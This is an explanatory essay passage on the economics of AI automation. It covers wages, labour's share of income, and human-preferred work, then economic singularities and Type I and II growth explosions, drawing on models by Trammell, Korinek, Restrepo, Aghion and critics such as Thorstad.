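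Korinek points out that for most of history people earned roughly what it took to stay alive. Land was the scarce resource, and population grew until an extra worker produced about as much as they ate. Wages rose far above that level only after the Industrial Revolution, when labour became the scarce resource. Freeman compares a future of cheap robots to the one Thomas Malthus feared in 1798, except that the endless production of robots, rather than population growth, would push wages down.

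But unlike horses, people own things such as homes, savings and shares in pension funds, so some of the income from machines and land goes to them. Someone with enough of these assets could live well even if their labour were worth nothing. People who own almost nothing and rely on their wages would be in much the same position as the horse.

People can also vote to tax the owners of machines, pay everyone an income or limit how much energy data centres use. Smith expects governments to do something like this before people starve, though his own examples give reason for doubt. Farms use so much of the Colorado River's water that nearby households sometimes run short, and growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India was then under British rule, and Indians couldn't vote their government out. Political protection works only while people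 have real power and the law is upheld, as a later section discusses.

Finally, unlike horses, people buy things, but businesses' need for customers doesn't by itself keep wages from collapsing. A company can sell to anyone with money, including other companies and the owners of machines. People who lose their wages can remain customers only if they have income from another source.

The analogy with horses therefore fails as a prediction that people will disappear, though it is still a valid warning that the labour market doesn't guarantee anyone a wage they can live on. Whether wages would fall below that level depends on the whole economy, including how quickly people build other kinds of capital, and in some models of full automation wages rise.

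### Work that people want from people

The ceiling on wages doesn't apply if customers want a person to do the work, because a robot can't offer the same thing at any price. Chess is the usual example. Computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, and the game has since become more popular. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, explains that spectators care about how a person wins as well as who wins. Similarly, he suggests, people may value a painting because somebody painted it, or want a priest or a nurse who can feel what they are going through.

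Susskind treats oversight separately, because many people believe a human ought to judge a criminal case or decide to fire a weapon, whatever they would prefer as customers. A law requiring this would create jobs that machines couldn't take by doing the work for less. But he doubts the belief will last if people hold it because they think humans make better decisions, since machines may come to make better ones. It is more likely to last if people think a human should decide even when a machine would do better.

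Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call work of this kind "nostalgic jobs". They also point out that people might work for structure, purpose or companionship even if they didn't need the pay. Governments could encourage such work if it made society more stable, though Korinek and Juelfs suspect that in the long run it would be better to provide these benefits in other ways.

The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful about how much paid work there will be. He published *What will be scarce?* in April 2026, and soon afterwards The Irish Times reported in *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) that Google DeepMind had made him its director of AGI economics. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June, he defined the "relational sector" as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved in producing them.

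Imas expects this sector to grow for the same reason that farming shrank. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people who become ten times richer don't eat ten times as much, and they spend the extra money on other things. He cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap is larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas argues that if AI makes everyone rich, people will spend more on the services that rich people already buy.

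He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This suggests that people find it harder to think of AI's work as unique. The experiment only tested art prints, so it doesn't show that people would pay extra for a human nurse.

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in areas such as education, care and hospitality. That number measures how large these industries are today, but it is weak evidence of how many customers insist on a person, because machines can't yet do most of this work. We don't know how many parents would still choose a human teacher if a machine taught their children better. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

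The economist Philip Trammell takes up the question of income in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a case in which even a weak taste for human work is enough. A person's wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of wellbeing and human services can never add more than one. But the supply of human services is fixed, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that an extra one is worth almost nothing. If prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to the buyer and L stays at 1, then human services take 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

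Trammell doesn't expect this, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP in the United States today. Machines that can do research would invent new products even faster.

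He adds that human services take time to enjoy. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not go to even a free concert, because they would have to give up something better. Rich people could also spend their money on other things that will stay scarce, such as land, historical artefacts or lawsuits against each other.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell questions the evidence from rich households. He says the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers. So we can't predict what people will buy after a century of new inventions by looking at what the rich buy today. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and argues only that it won't fall to zero.

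Trammell's history is persuasive about singers but less so about care, which has remained a large source of employment. He also admits that he might be wrong, because it is hard to imagine people preferring robot football to human football. Even if people keep watching human players, the income might not reach many people. A footballer can entertain a billion viewers at once, so a few stars could earn most of what the world spends watching sport, whereas a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time.

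## What happens to wages and labour's share of income?

The cost of a machine limits what anyone will pay a person to do the same job. That cost depends on how many machines people build and what else the machines need, so economists can't work out wages one job at a time. Trammell and Korinek compare models of the whole economy. In almost all of them, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do all the work. Wages vary much more across the models, from rapid growth to collapse.

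A falling share and rising pay can go together. If the share halves while output per worker quadruples, pay doubles.

### When people and robots are interchangeable

Suppose a robot can do anything a person can do, so that total output is simply what the machines make plus what the people make:

Y = BK + AL.

One more worker adds A units of output, however many machines there are, so the wage is A. One more machine adds B units, and this amount never falls as machines are added, because they no longer need people to run them. Just saving and building machines can therefore keep the economy growing, which is impossible in the standard model. As K grows, total output rises but the workers' part, AL, stays the same, so labour's share falls towards zero.

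Wages stagnate in this economy, but they don't fall. Many people expect them to, because a robot could do the same work with a little electricity. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that the electricity's owner could then charge a lot for it, because it could produce a lot of valuable goods. The berry picker in the last section was in a similar position, since an hour's pay could still buy an hour's berries.

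Wages would lose their main source of growth, though, because inventors would have little reason to make workers more productive. Once machines produce most of the output, making machines 1% more productive is worth more than doing the same for workers.

### When they are close substitutes

People and robots might instead be close but imperfect substitutes, with σ above 1 and finite. The table shows the earlier economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, in which workers start with 67% of income, as the number of machines grows and technology stays the same.

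| Machines | Output, perfect substitutes | Labour share | Pay per worker | Output, σ = 2 | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 67% | 0.67 | 100 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 17% | 0.67 | 296 | 39% | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 3,400 | 2% | 0.67 | 1,600 | 17% | 2.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 333,400 | 0.02% | 0.67 | 115,600 | 2% | 22.67 |

With σ = 2, labour's share of income falls to 2%, yet each worker earns 34 times as much as at the start. Output grows 1,156-fold, while labour's share shrinks to 1/34 of its starting level. Pay rises because machines don't fully replace what people do, and that work becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful.

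Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors provide equipment for the newcomers. If their skills differ, existing workers gain overall, because each group can do what it is relatively good at. Some existing workers may still lose, especially those whose skills are most like the newcomers'.

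That group of losers could be large. Trammell describes an economy in which robots perfectly replace one kind of worker and complement another. If workers can't switch, full automation raises pay for those the robots complement but might lower it for those they replace, who could be almost everyone. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a milder split, in which AI slows pay growth for cognitive work and speeds it up for other work.

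Economists can't yet say which half of the table is closer to the truth. They estimate that σ is no more than 1 for today's machines, but they can't measure it for robots that haven't been built. If substitution were even slightly imperfect, stagnant wages would eventually start to rise.

Labour's share stays constant in one special case, where robots can build more robots without help, making consumer goods still takes people, and σ is exactly 1. If the stock of machines then grows by 30% a year and capital's share in consumer goods is one third, consumption grows by 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the exact value of σ. If σ were any higher, labour's share would fall, and if it were any lower, the shortage of workers would hold back consumption.

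### When robots compete for the workers' tools

Both halves of the table treat all machines as alike. In reality some machines replace people, while others, such as a driver's lorry or a surgeon's operating theatre, make people more productive. Investors can put their money into either. Trammell and Korinek show what this does to wages in an economy with a robot sector and a human sector:

Y = B × R + E^α × (AL)^(1 − α).

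R is the capital in robots, E is the equipment that people work with, and α is equipment's share of income in the human sector. One more unit of capital in robots earns B. If capital earns more in robots than in equipment, investors withdraw equipment from workers until the equipment that remains also earns B.

Suppose α is one third and robots become four times as productive. Equipment then has to earn four times as much, which happens only when each worker has an eighth as much of it, so each worker produces and earns half as much. Total output still rises, because the robots produce far more than the workers have lost.

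Wages rise only if productivity in the human sector grows fast enough to make up for the lost equipment:

growth of A > α/(1 − α) × growth of B.

If equipment's share, α, is one third, wages rise only if A grows more than half as fast as robot productivity, B. If A keeps growing at its historical 2% a year, wages grow by 1% a year when B grows by 2% and stay flat when B grows by 4%. If B grows by 10% a year, wages fall by about 3% a year and halve in 23 years. If α were one half, A would have to grow faster than B for wages to rise.

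Robots could easily pass the 4% mark. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI test score has been falling 13-fold a year, though a whole robot, with its motors and batteries, will improve much more slowly. The 2% for human productivity may also be too high once inventors focus on robots. Trammell considers this competition for capital an important reason for pessimism about wages. He says economists in particular tend to overlook it because they are used to assuming that more capital must help workers.

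### When land is scarce

So far, people could make more of everything except labour. Robots also need land, minerals and energy, and some of these are fixed factors, whose quantity nobody can increase. If land receives a constant share s of income and machines do all the work, output grows in the long run at

growth of Z / s.

This is Zeira's formula from earlier, with land in place of labour. If Z again grows by 1.33% a year and land's share of income is 5%, output grows by about 27% a year, enough to double every three years. With a land share of 10%, output grows by 13% a year. In both cases growth settles at a constant rate, whereas without the land constraint it would keep accelerating.

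Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of today's economy at just under 5%. They note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, so energy use has room to grow. But if machines can't easily substitute for some resource, its share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and its scarcity can eventually stop growth altogether.

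Land makes the outlook for wages worse. If people and robots are interchangeable, each new robot leaves less land for every worker and robot, which makes them all less productive. Suppose robots increase the effective workforce a thousandfold and technology stays the same. Pay then falls by 29% if land's share of income is 5%, and by 87% if it is 30%.

Better technology can stop wages falling if it makes people and robots more productive at the same rate. Wages then settle at a constant level, even though output is growing by 27% a year. If inventors improve only the robots, a person can do the work of an ever smaller fraction of a robot, and wages fall towards zero.

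A little complementarity between people and robots is enough to reverse this. When all progress goes into machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages amounts to land's share being less than 1/σ. If land's share is 5%, wages rise as long as σ is below 20. Wages would therefore fail to rise only if robots were almost perfect replacements for people, or if land mattered much more than it does today.

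Average prices can also hide changes in what workers can buy. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, suggests that wages, like the prices of computers and robots, might fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food. A worker whose pay kept up with average prices could then buy more computing but less food.

### How high wages bring in the robots

In each of these economies, robots have somehow become good and cheap enough to use. Trammell and Korinek also discuss economist Robin Hanson's 2001 point that ordinary wage growth would eventually make even very expensive robots worth building.

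Suppose engineers know how to build a robot that can do any job, but owning and running it costs $1 million a year. Nobody buys one to replace a worker who earns $60,000. If wages grow by 2% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker after about 142 years. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if equipment receives one third of income, firms start building such robots when the value of equipment per worker reaches half the price of a robot.

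From then on, investors can add to the workforce by building robots, so more capital no longer makes labour scarcer or raises wages. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages can still rise as general technology (Z) improves, but they fall if robots improve more than three times as fast as Z. If Z grows at 1.33% a year, wages fall when robots improve by more than 4% a year, the same limit as before.

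The argument assumes that such a robot is possible at some price and that wages keep growing, but it doesn't require rapid progress in AI. It also assumes that robots don't become more expensive as wages rise, which they might if building them took much more labour than making other things. If these assumptions hold, the Kaldor facts could not all last, because steady wage growth would itself end the steady labour share. Trammell and Korinek conclude that governments would find it hard to protect labour's share for ever by steering technology.

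### Work that growth can do without

The models so far contain little detail about which jobs people would do. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't require. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. He suggests that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics.

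Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If some of it were left to people alone, its supply would stay fixed while the supply of everything else grew, so using computing power to do it would become more and more worthwhile.

People may keep the supplementary work forever, but that doesn't make their wages rise. Their pay is still capped by the price of the computing power that could do the same work. If restaurant pay rose above that price, restaurants would automate. They keep human staff because plenty of people will work for less.

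Labour's share then depends on how much computing power it would take to replace everybody:

labour's share ≤ computing power needed to replace all workers / (that amount + the world's computing power).

Once the world's computers can do 99 times as much work as its people, labour receives at most 1% of income. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could ultimately reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion brains can perform at most about 10²⁸, so labour's share would be too small to measure.

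He nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to. They would make as much there as they earned before. If wages outside the zone were lower than that, someone could profit by setting up such a zone, and wages would rise until the opportunity disappeared. The argument applies to workers as a whole, so some could still be worse off.

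It also assumes that people need only each other's labour. Restrepo says that it fails if the zone needs land or another limited resource, because the people there have to outbid the AI economy for it. The same is true of equipment. His old economy has no machines, but the workers who lost their lorries to the robot sector would still need lorries in a zone without robots, and would have to rent them at a price that robots had driven up.

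Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions the assumption that machines can do everything. Moravec's paradox is that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, take machines far more computing than mathematics does. If some essential physical task could never be automated, labour would always keep a positive share of income. In Bara's numerical example, workers keep half of all income after cognitive work is automated and lose it only when machines can also do physical work, after about 92 years.

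The 92-year figure is based on computing power growing by about 22% a year. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips, measured in computing power, has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, Bara's threshold for physical work would arrive in about 22 years. Permanent protection requires a task that is both essential and impossible to automate, and it isn't clear that any physical job is both.

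### Collapse before the last task

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, workers keep their share of income only if automation goes at the right pace. Korinek and Suh (2024) model other paces in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work into tiny tasks, such as recognising an expression on a student's face, and treat new occupations as new combinations of these tasks. A new job therefore doesn't help people for long if machines can already do all its tasks.

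One of their examples has enough capital to do ten times as much work as the whole workforce. Tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.2), and the amount of capital stays fixed as automation spreads. The table shows results from their formula, with the wage set at 1 when machines do nothing.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
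| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Automation is very good for workers at first, because there is plenty of capital to put to use and people can concentrate on the tasks that hold production back. Once about 83% of tasks are automated, too many people are competing for too few tasks, and the wage falls by 85% within a few more percentage points of automation. At 91%, when 9% of tasks still need a person, each of those tasks has as much labour as each automated task has capital. Some people then have to work alongside machines on the same tasks, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

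In general, labour stops being scarce when the share of automated tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K and L measure how much work capital and labour could each do. The value of σ doesn't affect this tipping point, so workers aren't safe just because the remaining tasks are essential. More capital helps workers by raising the tipping point, from 91% if capital could do ten times as much work as people to 95% if it could do twenty times as much.

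Korinek and Suh therefore describe the transition as a race between automation and the building of machines. Under their main assumptions, wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Faster automation raises wage growth to a peak of 18% a year, reached when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks annually. If they take over 15%, wages grow by only 6% a year. If they take over more than 18%, automation outpaces the building of machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns.

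They also simulate full automation at a fixed date. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves some tasks that machines take over only slowly. Wages collapse, but people keep building machines, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages recover.

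These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Growth settles at 18% a year after full automation largely because each unit of capital is assumed to produce half a unit of output annually. Trammell also rejects Korinek and Suh's method for calculating how low wages fall. They fit a formula to today's economy, then change how easily machines can replace people while holding another number in the formula fixed. The data don't show which number to hold fixed, and a different choice could give a much higher wage without changing the mechanism of the collapse.

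Scarce resources make it harder for wages to keep rising. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year. In their simulation, a government can protect wages by slowing automation, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

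Restrepo adds that how the transition unfolds depends on what is limiting automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but algorithms aren't yet good enough, a breakthrough can suddenly automate the last task in an occupation. Workers who earned a premium because nobody else could do that task lose that premium immediately.

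### When average wages have to rise

Some economists have tried to prove that technology can't hurt workers as a group. Caselli and Manning (2017) show in *Robot Arithmetic* that better technology raises the average wage if the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, doesn't rise relative to the price of consumer goods. Their main assumptions are that doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, and the interest rate stays constant.

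Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital and makes 100 units of output a year. Interest and wear on the capital cost 33, and workers receive the other 67. A new technology then raises output to 110 units with the same capital and labour. If the interest rate hasn't changed, the owners of capital still receive 33, so workers receive 77. People may respond by building more machines, but the owner of each new machine receives only what it adds to output, so workers keep their gain.

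Even when the result holds, labour's share can fall if people build enough new machines. Only one type of worker has to gain, but all of them do if people can move freely between occupations. Caselli and Manning note that the price of investment goods has been falling relative to consumer goods.

Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the idea to the 1965 work by Herbert Simon that Freeman also drew on. Simon thought technology could lower wages only if it needed so much extra capital that interest rates rose sharply. In the example above, each percentage-point rise in the interest rate moves three units of income from workers to the owners of capital. If the rate rises by more than 3⅓ points, workers lose more than the ten units they gained.

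Full automation could easily raise the interest rate. Normally, diminishing returns bring the rate back down as people save more, but when machines no longer need workers, the return on capital stays at B however much people save. If people and robots are interchangeable, better robots raise the return on capital by just enough to offset the workers' gain exactly, so wages stagnate. If robots also compete with workers for equipment, the higher return more than offsets that gain and wages fall.

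If production also needs land, doubling the machines and workers no longer doubles output, which breaks another of the theorem's assumptions. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that if robots needed a rare mineral, its owners, rather than workers, could receive the benefits, and that wages could fall if technology gave firms more power to raise prices. Their theorem is sound and is good evidence against the idea that any labour-saving machine makes workers poorer, but its assumptions are least likely to hold when machines can do everything.

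### Which conclusion fails first

The first standard conclusion to fail is that labour's share of income stays steady. In Korinek and Suh's example, the share has already fallen to 78% when wages peak, so a country could report record pay while workers receive a shrinking share of its income. With close substitutes, labour's share falls almost to zero even though wages never fall.

Wages follow productivity only while labour's share of income stays constant, so they stop following it once that share changes. Average income still rises in these models, and people can still find work at some wage. Whether they are better off depends on how fast their pay grows and on how much of the capital they own.

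Labour's share of income can fall like this without a singularity. In the table of close substitutes, it falls from 67% to 2% with no new technology. With land as the bottleneck, it goes to zero while growth stays at 27% a year.

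## What is an economic singularity, and does the theory break there?

The economy with scarce land grew by 27% a year, and that rate never rose. Some writers would call that a singularity and others wouldn't. So we need to know which kind of singularity people mean before asking whether ordinary economics holds "unless there is a singularity".

### One word, several meanings

The word "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology speeding up until it approached "some essential singularity", beyond which human life could not go on as before.

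In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He was writing about machine intelligence, not national income.

The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called it a point "where our old models must be discarded", because people can't foresee what minds far beyond their own will do. The inventor Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, used the word to mean a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that growth rates would be extreme but would "still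 be finite".

Economists have tried to define a singularity in terms of economic growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines it as a boundary after which improvements in computing make growth rise sharply, and he sets the threshold at 20% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, prefer the term "explosive growth" and set the threshold at 30%. A steady growth rate can exceed either threshold. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, a machine that replaces a worker costs $15,000 and people save a fifth of their income, so output grows by about 30% a year even though technology never improves.

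Aghion and colleagues give the most precise definitions of an economic singularity. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth at a constant rate, however high, is neither type. Aghion and colleagues think Kurzweil expected Type I and Vinge expected Type II. Writers who give a year for the singularity may therefore mean either the start of faster growth or the date when some quantity becomes infinite.

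### When machines make everything

Once machines do every task, adding more of them no longer brings diminishing returns, and output is simply proportional to capital:

Y = Z × K.

Economists call this an AK model, because textbooks usually write A for technology and K for capital. Suppose again that people invest a fifth of output and a twentieth of the capital wears out each year. If each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, investment adds a tenth to the capital stock and wear removes a twentieth. A fully automated economy with unchanging machines therefore grows at a constant 5% a year indefinitely.

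An explosion needs the machines to keep improving as well. The growth rate of output is then

growth of Z + (share of output invested × Z) − depreciation.

As Z rises, each machine makes more output, which pays for more new machines. Suppose Z starts at 0.25 and improves by 2% a year. At first, investment only replaces worn-out machines, so output also grows by 2% a year. After 35 years, Z has doubled and output grows by 7% a year. After 70 years, it grows by 17%. The growth rate keeps rising without ever becoming infinite, which makes this a Type I explosion.

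Nordhaus gets a similar result without assuming that machines can do everything. If machines and people are substitutes, with σ above 1, machines' share of income approaches 100% and the economy behaves more and more like an AK model. In his simulation with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year, and a σ of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years." Wages also accelerate, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although workers receive almost none of total income.

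### Infinite output at a finite date

In the AK example, technology improved by 2% a year whatever happened in the economy. A Type II explosion can occur if better technology also speeds up the search for more. Suppose the yearly improvement in Z is

c × Z^(1+ε),

where c is a constant. Dividing by Z gives a growth rate of c × Z^ε. If ε is zero, growth is constant. If ε is above zero, every improvement raises the growth rate.

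The date of the explosion follows from a short calculation. When Z rises by 1%, its growth rate g rises by ε percent, so g itself grows at the rate ε × g. This means that 1/g falls by exactly ε each year. If growth starts at 2%, 1/g starts at 50. With ε at 0.5, it falls by half a point a year and reaches zero after 100 years, when growth is infinite. In general, the explosion comes after

1/(ε × g₀) years,

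where g₀ is the starting growth rate. Output becomes infinite on the same date, because each doubling takes only 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and the whole endless series adds up to 100 years.

The table compares this economy with the AK example and with ordinary growth.

| Year | Ordinary growth | Type I example | Type II example |
|---|---|---|---|
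| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| 75 | 2% | 19% | 8% |
| 90 | 2% | 27% | 20% |
| 99 | 2% | 33% | 200% |
| 100 | 2% | 34% | infinite |

By year 50, halfway to the singularity, growth in the Type II economy has only doubled, and an economist at the time might reasonably attribute the increase to a few good decades. The Type I economy grows faster than the Type II economy until about year 93. Knowing which type of explosion an economy is heading for therefore doesn't tell us how soon growth will become fast.

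Aghion and colleagues show how technology could behave like this if machines did all the research. In their example, people still make all the goods. Better ideas raise output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines find more ideas. The loop is powerful because everyone can use the same idea at the same time. A second factory needs its own robots but can use the same robot design. Doubling both the machines and the ideas therefore more than doubles what the economy can do.

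In this example, growth explodes only if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. If each discovery makes the next one harder, growth slows even with fully automated research.

### An explosion without full automation

Machines don't have to do everything in another of Aghion and colleagues' examples. Output depends on technology, machines and a fixed number of workers:

Y = Z^η × K^α × L^(1−α).

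Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do, and η measures how strongly technology raises output. The number of researchers is also fixed, and each year's improvement in technology is proportional to

K^β × Z^φ,

where β is the share of research tasks that machines do. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps research, and it is negative if discoveries get harder. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

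η/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1.

Suppose that α, β and φ are all one half and η is 1. A 1% improvement in technology eventually leads people to build 2% more machines, which eventually improve technology by 2%. Each round doubles the previous improvement, so growth explodes. If existing technology neither helps nor hinders research (φ = 0), growth explodes when machines do more than half the tasks in both production and research. If discoveries get much harder as technology advances (φ = −2), machines must do more than three quarters.

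The original proof of this condition had an error, which Trammell found and fixed. Charles Jones suspected there was a neater proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced one in December 2025. He published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026), which calls the left-hand side of the condition the "loop gain".

The example makes the condition look easy to meet by assuming that σ is exactly 1. At that value, enough extra machines can always make up for a shortage of people. If σ is lower, the tasks still done by people limit growth, which doesn't explode until machines do all of them. Trammell and Korinek put today's σ at no more than 1, so the example uses the value in that range most favourable to explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that σ is above 1 in research. If it were, ordinary investment in equipment would be enough to make incomes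 explode, even without automation.

### Intelligence without an economic explosion

Good's intelligence explosion and an economic singularity could happen separately. Aghion and colleagues imagine an AI that improves itself according to the Type II formula until its intelligence is infinite. But production also requires physical tasks, which intelligence alone can't do. In the earlier example, unlimited cognitive work only doubled output when σ was 0.5. Output explodes too only if the AI can keep finding ways to do physical work better. If the laws of physics limit how productive physical work can become, even an infinitely intelligent AI can't exceed that limit.

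Aghion and colleagues raise other objections to their own examples. Some essential tasks may resist automation. Good ideas may also run out, like fish in a pond. AI could be a much better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond." Some essential things are also hard to improve, however clever the designer. Power stations, for example, have become only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into work.

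Their last objection concerns incentives. Suppose each invention requires one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. If machines become so fast that each invention is replaced almost immediately, nobody has time to profit from it. Firms then stop paying for the human step, and growth tapers off. This objection no longer applies if machines can do the human step too.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Harris (2024) sets out Thorstad's reasons in *Summary*. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the power of their chips only by spending far more on research, because each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive. Better hardware also adds less intelligence than one might expect. The number of transistors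 in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, who was somewhat more intelligent than the average person and helped invent the computer, which the average person could not have done. Thorstad replies that one example can't show that the pattern continues at every level of intelligence.

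Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the research AI can do in a year. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling took three times as much research instead, it would take 50% longer than the one before. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't settle whether growth will accelerate, and Thorstad replied that he had never thought they did. He considers them one of several reasons to doubt a singularity, and thinks its supporters need strong evidence to overcome those doubts.

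Thorstad also complained that Sevilla was defending a different claim. Sevilla had said that AI might make growth up to ten times faster, but a jump from 2% to 20% is not a growth rate that keeps rising. Thorstad is right about that, and Aghion and colleagues make the same distinction. He was less convincing when he called it "deeply misleading" to say that growth had accelerated for most of human history. Ryan Greenblatt replied that growth rates have risen over the long run, whether smoothly or in steps.

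Thorstad's arguments count most against a sudden leap in intelligence within months. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme versions of the hypothesis highly improbable but rapid self-improvement credible. A Type I explosion doesn't need a sudden leap. In the AK example, machines improved by only 2% a year, and growth still reached 34% within a century.

### Slow growth and fast growth

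In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what would make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power, and looked at how much people are willing to save. People prefer to have things now, and those who expect to be richer later have even less reason to save. In his model, they therefore demand a return on savings of about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person, or 5% when that rate is 2%.

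Hanson concluded that an economy can grow in a slow mode or a fast mode. In the slow mode, better investment opportunities mainly lead people to save more, and the return stays close to 5%. A few very good opportunities make little difference, because firms race to exploit them first and waste most of the extra profit by starting too early. In the fast mode, people already save nearly as much as they ever will, so better technology raises returns and growth directly.

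Suppose x is the amount people save as a fraction of that upper limit. In Hanson's model, total growth is

x/(1 − x) × (3% − population growth).

Hanson estimated that x had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. With population growth at 1.4% a year, an x of 68% gives total growth of 3.4%, which matches the actual 1995 figure. An x of 90% would give growth of 14%, and 95% would give 30%. If the historical trend continued, x would approach 100% around 2150. That date comes from a line through four points, and he warned that the growth estimate for 1750 was very crude.

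He thought it unlikely that any single technology could bring on the fast mode sooner. Such a technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Free electricity wouldn't be enough, because consumers mostly pay for transporting it. Computers hadn't been enough either, partly because it takes a long time to train people who understand both computers and a particular business.

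A machine that can do any job comes much closer to meeting Hanson's condition, because almost every investment needs labour. Hanson modelled such machines three years later. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth in that model jumps from 4.3% a year to roughly 40% once the machines are widely used.

### What breaks

Every explosion described here comes from standard growth theory or a small extension of it. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that nothing in the theory keeps growth below 10%, and that an undergraduate model can produce an explosion with innocent-looking numbers. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require several things all at once. Machines would have to spread quickly through the whole economy and speed up research. People would have to keep spending most of their money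 on what machines make, firms would have to expect enough customers to justify investing, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage.

They dispute those assumptions but use the same theory as the people they disagree with. In that theory, growth is steady while labour is scarce and much faster once machines can replace workers. The Kaldor facts then no longer describe the economy, but the theory explains both why they held and why they ended.

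In a Type I explosion, the formula gives a finite answer for every year, even if the answer eventually becomes absurd. A Type II formula fails. In the example above, it gives no value for output in year 100, and for year 150 it gives four times the starting level, which is meaningless.

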